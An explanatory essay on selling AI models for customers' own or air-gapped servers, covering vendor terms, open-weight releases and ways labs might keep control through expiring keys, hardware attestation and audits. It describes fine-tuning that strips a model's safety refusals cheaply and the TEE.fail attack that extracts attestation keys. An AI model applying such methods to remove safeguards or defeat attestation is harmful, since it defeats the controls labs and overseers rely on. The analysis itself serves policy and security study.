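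Several companies now compete for customers who want to keep a model in their own building. Google began general sales of Gemini on air-gapped hardware in August 2025. Mistral, a French lab, signed a framework agreement with France's armed forces ministry to supply models that run on infrastructure under French control. Cohere, a Canadian lab, sells an AI workplace system called North that it says can run on as few as two graphics processors. Their standard terms differ, and a large government buyer can negotiate others:

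| Offer | Form | Terms on use | Safeguards after delivery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud | Closed weights on servers at the customer's site | Google's usage rules, unless the contract replaces them | Google cannot remotely monitor an air-gapped copy |
| Mistral's models | Some as free downloads, others under a commercial licence | Many downloads carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which does not restrict uses | The customer decides which filters to run |
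| Cohere's models and North | Private installation, air-gapped if the customer wants | Cohere's usage policy, through the contract | Cohere says it does not see the customer's data |
| Meta's Llama | Free download | A ban on military use, with an exception for the US government and some allies | Users can remove them |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Free download | Apache 2.0 and a short policy requiring users to obey the law | Users can remove them |

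OpenAI's rule for gpt-oss is close to the any-lawful-use term that the Pentagon demands. A stricter rule would have been hard to enforce, as Meta's experience with Llama shows. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a military intelligence tool from an early Llama model. Meta said this use was unauthorised and broke its policy, but it could not take the model back. The same month, Meta made its exception for American defence agencies and contractors. An American agency needed that exception only to comply with the licence, since it could have run the model without permission, as the Chinese researchers did.

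The safeguards trained into an open-weight model are also easy to remove. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish used one graphics processor and less than $200 to further train the largest Llama 2 chat model, with 70 billion parameters, until it refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two standard tests. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it acknowledged that attackers could do something similar and that it would be unable to add protections or revoke access later. Before the release, OpenAI had trained its own harmful versions to see how dangerous they became.

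Releasing a model's weights is the most complete way for a lab to avoid depending on the platforms. No cloud provider can stop people from using a model they have already downloaded. Volunteers similarly kept WikiLeaks' cables online after Amazon dropped the site. Websites that distribute models can remove a listing, but copies can spread by other routes. A lab that publishes its weights no longer has to fear that a platform will force it to weaken its safeguards, because any user can weaken them without the lab's permission. The lab also gives up the income it could have earned as the only seller.

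### Who gains power from an on-premise sale

The customer gains the most. After February 2026, the Pentagon could keep running Claude for months while it looked for a replacement, and Anthropic could not have switched off the installed copies. A hospital or bank with a model on its own servers would have similar protection from a dispute between Amazon and the AI lab that made the model.

Running a model on its own machines protects a customer less as time passes. The installed model keeps working but doesn't improve, and the customer still needs the lab for new versions. The contract may also forbid using the model after the contract ends, though if the model has no technical expiry, the lab would have to go to court to enforce that. A customer that expects to replace its model every few months gains only a few months of independence.

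Running models on customers' own machines gives a lab some independence from large cloud providers. If a provider threatens to delist the lab's models, the lab keeps its revenue from private installations, so it loses less by refusing the provider's demands. But the lab still depends on the same providers for the computing power to train its next model. On-premise sales also don't protect the lab from pressure by the customer. For example, the Pentagon's order to remove Claude applied wherever the model was running.

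Foreign sales shift the risk to before delivery, when the US government could use export law to block shipment of the weights. After delivery, the government would have to threaten the lab or the foreign customer to stop their use.

The main danger for safety policy is that a lab keeps its written rules but can no longer enforce them. A lab could tell the public that it forbids mass surveillance, sell an air-gapped copy of its model to an intelligence agency under that rule, and never learn whether the agency obeyed. Some of the customers most willing to pay for such privacy are also those whose uses a lab would most want to check.

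### Ways to keep some control

**Licence expiry** is the simplest remedy. The lab encrypts the weights and supplies a key that works for a fixed period. If a customer breaks the rules at a random point in that period and the lab finds out at once, the lab must still wait half the period on average for the key to expire, which is six months for a one-year key. A one-month key cuts the average wait to about two weeks, but someone must bring a new key into the secure site every month, and the customer can never be sure of having the model for more than a month.

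Software companies have used expiring licences for decades, including on machines without an internet connection. Applying them to AI weights is harder, because a customer who can extract the decrypted weights can run them in other software that ignores the date. The machine also needs a clock that the customer cannot turn back. A military buyer would see an expiring key as the kill switch it feared, unless the contract included a long grace period.

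**Hardware-based proof**, usually called remote attestation, solves part of this problem. When the machine starts, a secure processor computes a digital fingerprint of the software and signs it with a secret key built into the chip. The lab, or a device it trusts, compares the fingerprint with the approved version and releases the key that decrypts the weights only if they match, so a customer who had removed a filter would not get it. At an air-gapped site, the checking device has to be inside, or someone has to carry the signed result out.

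Nvidia's recent AI chips can produce a signed proof of which software is running, and Nvidia and Google have promoted this as protection for Gemini on customers' premises. The technology is sold commercially but is not yet strong enough to stop a determined owner of the machine. In October 2025, researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000. They placed a device between the processor and its memory, extracted the keys that sign these proofs on Intel and AMD systems, and showed that the attack could also undermine the protection on Nvidia's chips. The attack requires physical access, which on-premise customers have. Even a perfect proof would show only which software is running, not whether an analyst is using it to summarise a report or to follow a journalist.

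**Outside audit** is the only one of the three that could check how the customer uses the model. The monitoring built into Claude Gov already recorded a risk score for each prompt. An auditor with a security clearance could read the riskiest prompts and tell the lab only whether the customer had kept to the contract.

The scores would matter because random checks often miss rare breaches. If one prompt in a thousand broke the rules, an auditor who read 500 at random would have a 39% chance of finding at least one. The auditor would have to read about 3,000 to raise the chance to 95%. Reading the highest-scoring prompts first could take far less work if the scores were reasonably accurate.

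Security audits are routine, but audits of how a military customer uses a commercial AI model have barely begun, and no published Pentagon contract assigns them to an outsider. The Pentagon audited Anthropic's technology for malicious or accidental intrusions, and the government never told Judge Lin's court that it had found wrongdoing. That audit protected the customer from the lab, but checking whether the customer keeps to the lab's limits would require an auditor both sides trusted. The Pentagon's inspector general already has the clearances and reports to Congress, but the president can dismiss the inspector general, as Trump did in January 2025.
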